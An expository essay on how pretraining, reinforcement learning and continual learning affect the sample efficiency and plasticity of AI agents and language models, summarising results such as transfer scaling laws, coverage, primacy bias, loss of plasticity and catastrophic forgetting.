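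The software-repair method in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* did better than the plain method at equal compute, so the information about individual moves was worth more than additional ordinary attempts. This suggests that better feedback can be worth the compute it takes. The experiment covers only one kind of task and one budget, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would grow or shrink with more compute.

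Long tasks also slow training in a way that more chips can't fix. If an attempt lasts five hours and training needs 1,000 updates in sequence, the run takes about 208 days, whether the model makes ten attempts at once or ten thousand. A developer can shorten this by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns from attempts made by an older version of itself.

### Where samples stay expensive

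Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers may get past a shortage of training data fairly smoothly by letting agents generate their own experience in simulation and in the real world. Simulated experience gets cheaper with each generation of hardware, but the supply of real experience depends on how quickly events happen and how often anyone can observe them.

A fleet of 1,000 robots, each practising 20 hours a day, would take 50 days to collect a million hours of experience. At an assumed $10 an hour, that would cost $10 million. A large company could pay this, but the data might still not be enough. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that developers have already collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations, but their robots still can't do complex, open-ended work.

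Rare events take even longer to sample. A delivery robot that meets a particular danger once in 10,000 trips needs about a million trips to meet it 100 times. An engineer can stage a known danger in a simulator as often as needed, but not one that nobody has thought of.

A personal assistant has to learn from one person. If its user gives it five clear corrections a day, it collects about 1,800 a year. At that rate, even learner B would need about 550 years to collect enough. The assistant can learn what people generally want from other users, which leaves much less to learn, but only its own user can teach it how they differ from other people.

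Some outcomes take months to appear. A plant breeder sees the yield of a new variety once a season. Planting thousands of plots gives more samples from each harvest, but the relation between updates and samples still sets a minimum number of rounds. If an agent needed at least ten rounds to find a good variety, it would need at least ten harvests, even with unlimited land and compute. Judging the plants by their height in spring would give faster feedback, but if height is a poor guide to yield, the agent will learn to grow tall plants with little grain.

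### One training run, many copies

*The data black hole at the center of AI* explains why sample inefficiency matters much less for a language model than for a person. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, because they would be near the end of their career by the time they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. But a developer trains a language model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. A training run that costs $1 billion adds ten cents to each of ten billion sessions.

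The same reasoning applies to learners A and B on the robot. At $10 an hour, A's practice costs about $278,000 and B's about $2,800. Someone training one robot for one unusual workshop would choose B for that difference alone. A manufacturer that copies the trained program into a million robots pays 28 cents per robot for A and less than a cent for B, so it might well choose A if A were easier to build or slightly more reliable.

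Copying spreads the training over many agents, but even the first copy has to wait until training finishes. The manufacturer can shorten A's 3.2 years to 12 days by having a hundred robots practise at once, if the learner can use samples in batches that large. Practising in parallel doesn't help when lessons arrive in sequence, as the breeder's harvests do. Speed also matters more when knowledge goes out of date. A trading program that needs six months to learn a pattern gains nothing if the pattern lasts only three months, even with a million copies.

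Sutton expects people to copy intelligent robots and let the copies keep learning from where the original left off, instead of retraining each generation from the internet at enormous expense. Copies that share their experience could also encounter some rare events often. A million delivery robots making one trip a day would together meet the one-in-10,000 danger 100 times a day. Their maker would need a way to combine what they learn without damaging what each already knows, and the pooled experience would still include little about the habits of a particular household.

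## How much does a pretrained start save?

Pretraining can cut the samples an agent needs for a new task by a factor of hundreds if the task has little data. The saving shrinks as task data become plentiful, and a small pretrained network can even end up worse than one that started from random weights. If an untrained agent would almost never succeed by chance, pretraining can determine whether it learns from rewards at all.

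Part of the saving comes from reusable features. Suppose a robot's camera produces 1,000 numbers, and the robot has to find a weighted sum of them that predicts how firmly to grip an object. With 1,000 unknown weights, it needs about 1,000 examples. If an earlier task taught it to reduce those numbers to ten useful quantities, such as the object's width and tilt, it has only ten weights to learn and needs about ten examples.

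Pretraining also narrows the search. A learner that has to pick one rule out of a million needs about 20 yes-or-no answers if each rules out half the remaining candidates. If pretraining has already reduced the candidates to a thousand, the learner needs about 10. The saving is much larger when the learner can only try candidates one at a time, as in much of RL, because the number of trials then falls a thousandfold along with the number of candidates.

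### Waiting for the first reward

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an agent with a pass-or-fail reward needs 1/p attempts on average to earn its first reward.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts to the first reward | Time at one attempt per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 seconds |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 12 days |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 32,000 years |

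Pretraining can change p enormously, because most tasks take several steps. Suppose a task has twelve steps and an untrained agent gets each one right with probability 0.1. Its chance of completing the task is 10⁻¹². If pretraining raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the chance of completing the task rises to 0.28, and the agent needs between three and four attempts on average. A ninefold improvement on each step therefore makes completing the whole task about 280 billion times more likely.

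The calculation assumes that only the finished task earns a reward. If the environment rewarded each correct step, and the agent could learn a step from one success, even the untrained agent would need only about 120 attempts. Detailed rewards can therefore partly replace pretraining, but someone has to design them. Vitchutripop and colleagues instead pretrained their four-legged robot in many parallel simulations, because learning to walk from scratch from a single stream of experience is so inefficient.

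### Measuring the saving in data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data pretraining saves when a language model learns to predict Python code. They trained some models on Python from scratch and pretrained others on ordinary text first. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained model of the same size. When Python was scarce, it followed

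D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters, not counting the vocabulary. For pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. Pretraining is therefore worth about 475 times the Python the model receives. The measured curves give a factor nearer 1,000 for this case, so the formula is only a rough guide. With ten times as much Python, the formula's factor falls to 72.

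The pretraining text contained 24 billion characters, about 170 times as many as the Python code it replaced. Pretraining is still worthwhile if text is much easier to get than task data, or if the developer can reuse the model for many tasks.

The type of pretraining data matters too. When half of it was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. With this mix, the same 40-million-parameter model gains about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much as from text alone. Larger models also transfer more, with D_T growing by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase in parameters.

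Pretraining could do harm when Python data was plentiful. Models with about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Some pretrained models never caught up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that would bring a model within 1% of its best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare pretraining to starting weights so bad that the network can't recover from them. They did little tuning for this case and note that large models might behave differently. A network can also lose plasticity through long training on a changing task.

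The 2021 formula leaves out the amount of pretraining data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds it, along with a "transfer gap" that determines how efficient fine-tuning could become with unlimited pretraining. A developer can rely on more pretraining if the gap is small, but has a reason to collect task-specific data if it is large. In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025), which covers image tasks, the amount of pretraining data had the greatest effect on performance, followed by model size and then the amount of fine-tuning data.

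### Learning from a prompt

Pretraining can also produce a model that learns without changing its weights. Every document a language model trains on has its own names, style and patterns, and the model predicts the later parts better if it uses the earlier ones. Over trillions of tokens, small weight changes add up to a general method for doing this. The model can then learn a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

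Hernandez and colleagues report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 10 to 15 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with a few worked examples in the prompt than with none. They tried to explain the gain with their formula. For a model of GPT-3's size, text pretraining alone would be equivalent to training on 370 million characters of Python, and 300 characters of examples would multiply that by 2.8. This explanation is speculative because it extends the formula to models a hundred times larger and datasets 100,000 times smaller than those they tested, and treats examples in a prompt like fine-tuning data.

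A pretrained model can learn quickly from examples with very little compute because so much compute went into pretraining. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 5 × 10¹² FLOP to read 300 tokens of examples. Pretraining Qwen3-8B, a model of that size, took about 350 billion times as much.

### What the base model has to cover

When developers train a language model with RL, they start from a pretrained base model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give the 1/p argument a formal version. Their coverage coefficient is

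C = the largest value of (probability of an answer under the best policy / its probability under the base model).

C is roughly the number of answers an agent has to draw from the base model before it finds a very good one by chance. If the best policy would give an answer half the time and the base model gives it once in 2,000 attempts, C is at least 1,000.

A standard method that learns only from its own samples may need about C rewards. Methods that deliberately look for informative answers can learn from a number of rewards that doesn't depend on C. But Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must still draw about C answers from the model, up to a limit set by how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. A poor base model therefore increases the compute an agent needs, but not necessarily the amount of feedback.

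This matters when feedback is expensive, such as when each reward requires a laboratory experiment. An agent might then generate a million proposals but test only a few hundred. The proofs cover a simplified model, equivalent to a language model in which only the last layer learns, so they don't give figures for a real language model.

A developer who wants a base model suited to RL might choose the one with the lowest loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show why this can be a mistake. They measure how often an answer drawn from the training distribution is at least N times less likely under the model:

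coverage profile at N = probability that (data probability / model probability) ≥ N.

A low value of the coverage profile means the model can find nearly all the answers in about N attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, where the model makes N attempts and keeps the best.

For example, suppose every question has one correct answer. Model A gives it with probability 0.1 on every question. Model B always gives it on 90% of the questions, but with probability 0.001 on the other 10%.

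| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Questions solved in 1 attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Questions solved within 100 attempts | over 99.9% | 91% |
| Coverage profile at N = 100 | 0 | 10% |

Model B has the lower loss and is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. Model A is the better start for RL if training allows 100 attempts per question, because nearly every question will then produce at least one correct attempt to reinforce. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, on a graph problem, a model's coverage got worse during training while its loss kept improving.

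### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If RL can only reinforce answers that the base model already gives, pretraining limits what the agent can learn as well as saving samples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 math problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

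| RL training steps | pass@1 on test problems | pass@256 on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the success rate on the first attempt, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model when each had 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, a hard 30-problem mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 problems and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the 25 hardest problems that a base model solved on another test. For 24 of them, at least one solution had correct reasoning.

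*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 29 school mathematics problems that a smaller model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This kind of RL doesn't let the model solve problems it previously couldn't, but it is still valuable because raising the chance of success from 1% to 50% cuts the average number of attempts needed from 100 to 2.

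Other experiments did find new abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen its programs before. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail RL did not help, as expected from the 1/p argument. Sun and colleagues then warmed the model up by rewarding it for each test case its program passed, before switching back to pass-or-fail rewards. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

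Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could check every step of the learning. They pretrained a small network to rewrite strings of letters with simple rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, applying one rule at a time took too long, and the pretrained network solved none of them in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved such problems within 16 attempts by using shortcuts it had never seen, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

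The token limit created much of this difficulty, so the base model might have solved some of the problems with more tokens. But the shortcuts were new, and RL found them reliably only if the pretraining data showed the reducing rules applied one after another. Data with the same share of reducing steps but without these chains wasn't enough.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

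Much of the disagreement comes from differences in task difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. When RL used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42 percentage points.

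The same study measured how little pretraining can be enough for RL to carry a skill over to another setting. The models learned arithmetic in one kind of story, while simple problems set in another kind of story made up a varying share of the pretraining data. RL failed to carry the skill over to the second kind of story when that share was 0% or 0.1%, but succeeded at 1%, even on problems of 20 operations.

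A model that can do every step of a task may still not learn to combine them through RL. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small language models until they performed every basic step reliably. Some still failed to improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest number of examples that combined the steps was enough to make RL work.

A few examples can help larger models too. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then trained it with RL. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered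 it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability came from the teacher, so the result isn't evidence for RL alone, but it does show that a developer can use a few examples to move a task from practically impossible to difficult.

The base model therefore limits what RL can achieve, but RL can extend that limit if the model has the necessary parts and receives some reward for progress. Yue and colleagues studied fairly short training runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and left open whether much more RL would change the outcome.

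### Why AlphaGo Zero could start from random play

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, started with random moves and beat an earlier version that had first learned from human games. The programs differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, but it shows that an agent can reach superhuman skill in Go without them.

With self-play, an agent gets useful rewards from the first game instead of waiting a long time for one. A random player would almost never beat a master, but it wins about half its games against a copy of itself. Its opponent improves as it does, so the games stay suitably difficult throughout training. An agent learning to write code that passes a test suite has no such opponent, and a random program will practically never pass.

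The game itself also helps, because a Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, and even random legal moves lead to a finished game that the computer can score exactly. A language model has tens of thousands of options at every step, and Yue and colleagues give this as a main reason that RL on language models needs a pretrained start. The drawback, they say, is that attempts that depart from what the model learned in pretraining mostly fail, so RL tends to push it back toward familiar answers.

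Finally, experience has to be easy to generate in large amounts, as it is for any game whose rules a computer can apply exactly. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, played 140 million games of Go, according to Hernandez and colleagues. A household robot has no exact simulator of the homes it will work in, and it can't practice loading a real dishwasher 140 million times.

### Copying instead of starting again

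Even when learning from scratch is possible, it rarely has to happen more than once. An animal inherits a starting point from evolution, a slow form of pretraining, but has to learn the rest for itself. Sutton expects robots to be copied, so a new robot would also inherit what the previous one had learned. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, he gives this as a reason to care less about the knowledge people build into robots.

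Suppose a robot needs 100 million samples to learn its job from scratch, and a copy of it needs another 100,000 to adapt to a new workshop. Training a thousand robots from scratch would take 100 billion samples. Training one and copying it would take about 200 million, a 500-fold saving. However, the copies would inherit the first robot's mistakes, and the saving depends on the copies still being able to learn.

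## Can earlier training make later learning worse?

Earlier training can make an agent forget old skills when it learns new ones, reduce its ability to learn anything new, or leave it biased toward the first data it saw. In small networks, researchers have found ways to remove most of this harm, but these methods usually need more compute or memory, or reduce performance. Pretraining seems to harm large language models less, but fewer researchers have tested the remedies on them.

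Catastrophic forgetting happens because different skills share the same weights. Suppose a robot uses one weight to set its grip on both eggs and bottles. Eggs need a value of 0.2 and bottles need 0.8. If the robot practises only with bottles, training moves the weight to 0.8, and the robot starts breaking eggs.

Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn new skills. A robot that has lost plasticity may still handle eggs perfectly, but it learns to hold a bottle more slowly or less well than a new robot would. Training can cause this by leaving parts of the network inactive or making the weights very large.

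A robot with primacy bias has fitted its first few attempts so closely that it can't learn well from later ones, even if they contain all the information it needs.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, replacing all the weights with random ones restores the ability to learn but erases every skill.

### When a head start lowers the final result

Warm starting means continuing from the weights of an earlier training run when new data arrive, instead of restarting from random weights. It saves time, but *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) found that it can make the final network worse.

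They split a set of labelled photographs into two random halves. One network trained on one half until it stopped improving, then on all the photographs. Another trained on all of them from the start. Both learned to classify the training images equally well, but the first, warm-started network usually did worse on new images. The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer network on new images from three datasets.

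| Dataset and training method | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers), Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Both halves came from the same collection, so a change in the data can't explain the gap. Even a few passes over the first half did damage. Logistic regression, a simple model whose training can't get stuck in a poor local solution, was almost unaffected.

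Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate. Some warm-started networks matched those trained from scratch, but took about as long to train. The final weights of these warm-started networks had little in common with their starting weights, which suggests that they had lost most of what they learned from the first half of the data. Standard regularisation helped both kinds of network but didn't eliminate the gap between them.

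A simple adjustment called shrink and perturb worked better. Before each new round of training, it sets

new weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise,

with λ between 0 and 1. A warm-started network is already confident about the old images, so they produce small gradients and the new images dominate training. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident. In a simple ReLU network with L layers and no constant terms, it multiplies the outputs by λ^L. With λ = 0.6 and three layers, the outputs shrink to 22% of their former size, but the highest-scoring answer stays the same. The old images then produce larger gradients again, which balances the two groups.

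When Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time, shrinking with λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch and took much less training time. The saving can be large for a developer who receives data regularly. After ten years, a developer who retrained from scratch every month on all the data so far would have processed 7,260 months' worth of data (1 + 2 + … + 120), about 60 times as much as they had collected.

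These results are consistent with the benefits of pretraining. Warm starting usually helped when the new task had little data, but a random start often did better when there was more. This is similar to the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in small models trained on Python. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the two, so a developer wouldn't have to predict which start would do better.

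### Stuck on the first experiences

In reinforcement learning, a bad start can also affect the data an agent collects later. For example, an agent that has learned to fall over mostly collects data about falling over.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether earlier training can make later learning worse, using the replay-buffer agent SAC in a simulated four-legged robot. They let the agent collect 100 steps of experience and updated it 100,000 times on those steps before resuming normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

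No designer would train an agent that way, but a milder version of the problem appeared in an agent trained with nine updates per step. That agent also performed poorly, so the researchers gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it.

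Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Each score in the table is the average of the middle half of the results. On Atari, 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. The maximum score on the robot tasks is 1,000.

| Agent and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari with about two hours of play | 0.380 | 0.478 |
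| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | 569 | 762 |

Resets let an agent make more updates per step without overfitting as badly, so they make it easier to save samples by using more compute. Performance drops sharply after each reset. In one running task, SAC recovered within a few thousand steps, a small part of the 200,000 between resets, but it was making 32 updates per step. A real robot, unlike a simulated one, might break if it kept falling over during those steps.

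The method also needs memory. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the buffer at regular intervals, performance suffered badly. A streaming agent would have nothing to relearn from after a full reset.

### Losing the ability to learn

Resets work well when an agent can relearn one task from stored experience. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder case of an agent that faces thousands of tasks in a row.

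Researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into a long sequence of small tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. ImageNet's 1,000 categories give about half a million possible pairs. For each pair, the network made 250 passes over 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder and the network never repeated an old one, so a fall in accuracy meant it was getting worse at learning.

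Networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version of the work, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a drop from 89% to 77%.

In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, with five new kinds added at a time. The network kept training on the old kinds too, which should have kept it from forgetting them. Its earlier training helped at first, and it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage. After 40 kinds, the earlier training began to hold it back, and at 100 it was 5% less accurate than the retrained network.

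An agent can lose plasticity even in a world that never changes. Dohare and colleagues used PPO, the batch method described earlier, to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. Its training data still changed whenever its behaviour did.

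In the failing networks, many units had become inactive, others had become similar to each other, and the weights had often grown. An inactive ReLU unit can be hard to revive because if it outputs zero for every input, its gradient is also zero and ordinary training never changes it. Some popular techniques, including Adam and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse in these tests. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, often reduced it.

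### How continual backpropagation works

A network trained by backpropagation, the backward pass described earlier, starts with random weights. These give the units a variety of roles, but training gradually uses up that variety. Continual backpropagation adds more by occasionally replacing the least useful unit with a new random one:

1. The network makes a prediction and adjusts its weights as usual.
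2. The program updates a usefulness score for each hidden unit.
3. It sets aside units that are too new to judge. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, a unit had to be more than 1,000 updates old before it could be replaced.
4. It adds a small fraction of the remaining units, such as one in 100,000, to a running count. When the count passes one, it picks the unit with the lowest score.
5. It gives this unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Training then continues.

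The score is a running average:

score ← 0.99 × score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of |outgoing weights|).

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that add up to 2 contributes 1 to this average before the 0.01 weighting. A unit with an output of 0.01 and the same outgoing weights contributes only 0.02, so the program would replace it first. In a layer of 512 units, replacing one in 100,000 at each update means one replacement about every 200 updates.

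The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it can't disturb the rest of the network. Zero weights also give the unit a score of zero, so without the waiting period the program would replace it immediately.

Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-object experiment and did best on the ImageNet tasks, where networks trained with L2 regularisation alone also kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On the walking robot, L2 alone prevented the collapse but kept the weights so small that the agent couldn't settle on good behaviour. With continual backpropagation and a little L2, the agent kept improving for all 50 million steps. Without L2, the results of continual backpropagation depended heavily on the exact settings.

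The method needs little extra compute. Scoring the units takes roughly one addition per weight at each update, while training takes about six operations per weight for every example in the batch. But the method doesn't solve forgetting, because ordinary updates can still overwrite the skills stored in useful units, even though replacements leave those units alone.

### Language models can train for too long

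Developers often train small language models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that this extra training can make a model harder to fine-tune later.

In one experiment, pretraining a model on 30% more text made it worse after fine-tuning. Researchers took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

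The cause seems to be that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to change. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to small models, those with longer pretraining lost more of their ability. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, so it damages what an overtrained model already knows and sometimes also leaves the model worse at the new task.

A simplified linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first, then weaker ones. If a pattern has strength σ, learning it changes the error after adding noise by at least

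(2dγ² − σ) × σ,

where d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 1 can reduce the error, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. Weak patterns add little to the network's accuracy and give the noise something more to damage.

Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that this makes models more sensitive. This may be part of the explanation, but it probably isn't all of it. In Springer and colleagues' controlled tests, every small model finished with a learning rate of zero, and the ones trained on more text were still more sensitive.

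A developer can fine-tune with smaller updates to protect the model's old abilities, but the model may then learn the new task less well. The developer can also change the pretraining. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. Weight decay above the usual 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning, even in some cases where it made the pretrained model worse. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved the fine-tuned model's reasoning.

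Choosing a base model by its loss alone can therefore be a mistake, as it can when preparing a model for RL. But 140 tokens per parameter is far below the roughly 3,000 at which OLMo-1B had become harder to fine-tune. Han and colleagues warn that for very large or heavily overtrained models, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity.

### Do larger models suffer less?

Larger models keep their plasticity for longer. Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining effect in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) measured how the limit changes with model size.

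They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each before moving to the next. After each cycle of eight, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how quickly its error fell. Learning other languages at first made Vietnamese easier. Eventually this benefit began to shrink, and the point at which it did followed

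T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P the number of parameters, not counting the vocabulary. A model ten times larger lasts 6.7 times as long. The law puts the turning point for a 1-billion-parameter model at about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 9 trillion. Both figures are consistent with what Springer and colleagues found, although they extend the law well beyond the sizes tested.

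Adding capacity delays the turning point but takes a lot of compute. Doubling the time before the turning point requires about 2.3 times as many parameters, and so about 2.3 times the compute per token. The turning point is where the model performs best on Vietnamese, and the later changes were small, often around 1%. The 27-million-parameter model took about 320 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been after its first cycle. When it trained on all eight languages mixed together, it took 475 billion. So the loss can happen without abrupt changes of language, though they may speed it up.

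Compute-optimal training stops long before this point. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model trains on 20 billion tokens, about a ninetieth of the predicted limit. The risk is greater for small models trained for a very long time and for agents that never stop learning.

How soon such an agent would be affected depends on whether the damage comes from the number of tokens or the number of updates. If it comes from tokens, a 7-billion-parameter agent that learned from ten million tokens a day would take about 2,500 years to reach 9 trillion. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used batches of half a million tokens, so 9 trillion tokens correspond to only about 17 million updates. An agent that updated after every token would make that many in less than two days. Because they used the same batch size throughout, we can't tell from their results which number matters.

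The evidence on how model size affects forgetting is more mixed. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), larger models kept more of their ability to translate between languages left out of fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that larger models forgot more. *CapTrack* (2026) finds no consistent relation between size and forgetting across many abilities, although small models did lose more of their ability to cite sources.

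These studies used different tasks and training methods, and those differences may matter more than size. The amount of new data matters too. In the translation study, fine-tuning on about 54 million sentences caused much more forgetting than fine-tuning on 100,000, and some models lost nearly all ability to translate languages left out of the fine-tuning.

Some apparent forgetting may also be reversible. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites work suggesting that fine-tuning can change which task a model infers from a prompt without erasing the underlying ability. For example, a model fine-tuned to answer in French might answer an English question badly because it treats the question as a French exercise.

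### Can an existing model switch to continual learning?

In principle, a developer could let a finished language model keep updating its weights while people use it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed says this needs better algorithms, because updating all of a model's weights from one example damages its previous knowledge.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". His cure is to keep generating new units, as continual backpropagation does, and to use step-size optimisation, which learns a separate step size for each weight. For example, if a weight that supports basic grammar has a step size of 0.000001 and one that stores a user's preferences has a step size of 0.01, a correction that produces the same gradient for both will change the preference weight 10,000 times as much as the grammar weight. Typically, a weight's step size grows when its successive updates point in the same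 direction and shrinks when they cancel out.

Javed doubts that developers can simply apply such algorithms to an existing model. The algorithms learn how to learn while they learn about the world, so he would use them to train a foundation model from scratch. If he is right, developers would have to repeat the most expensive part of training to get a model that can keep learning.

Some companies already update deployed models with data pooled from many users. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this for its autocomplete model, according to Javed. Averaging over a large batch protects old knowledge because the peculiarities of individual examples mostly cancel out. If 10,000 users contribute equally to a batch, each has a ten-thousandth of the influence. The model can learn what programmers generally want, but not that one of them prefers unusual variable names. Javed counts this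 as continual learning but wants each user to be able to teach their own copy.

Experiments with robots suggest that a pretrained network can sometimes learn from one example at a time without special preparation. Besides testing the damaged leg described earlier, Vitchutripop and colleagues pretrained their robot with ordinary batch PPO, then suddenly changed where it had to go. The pretrained policy never succeeded at the new goals. After streaming updates, success peaked at 66%, or 85% for a version with layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale.

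Continual backpropagation had mixed results. It raised average success from 18% to 25% after the goal changed, but lowered it from 75% to 70% with the damaged leg. It also caused the largest drop in performance before anything had changed. The experiment is evidence against a general rule that continual learning must begin from scratch. It doesn't resolve Javed's concern about damage to a large model's knowledge, because these networks were tiny compared with a language model and the researchers didn't measure whether the robot forgot its original task.

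Replay, which mixes pretraining data into fine-tuning, is a more direct way to protect that knowledge. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that it greatly reduces forgetting. When the original data is unavailable, a language model can generate text that resembles it. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* combines replay with a penalty for changing the model's earlier predictions, and largely eliminates forgetting while the model still learns the new task.

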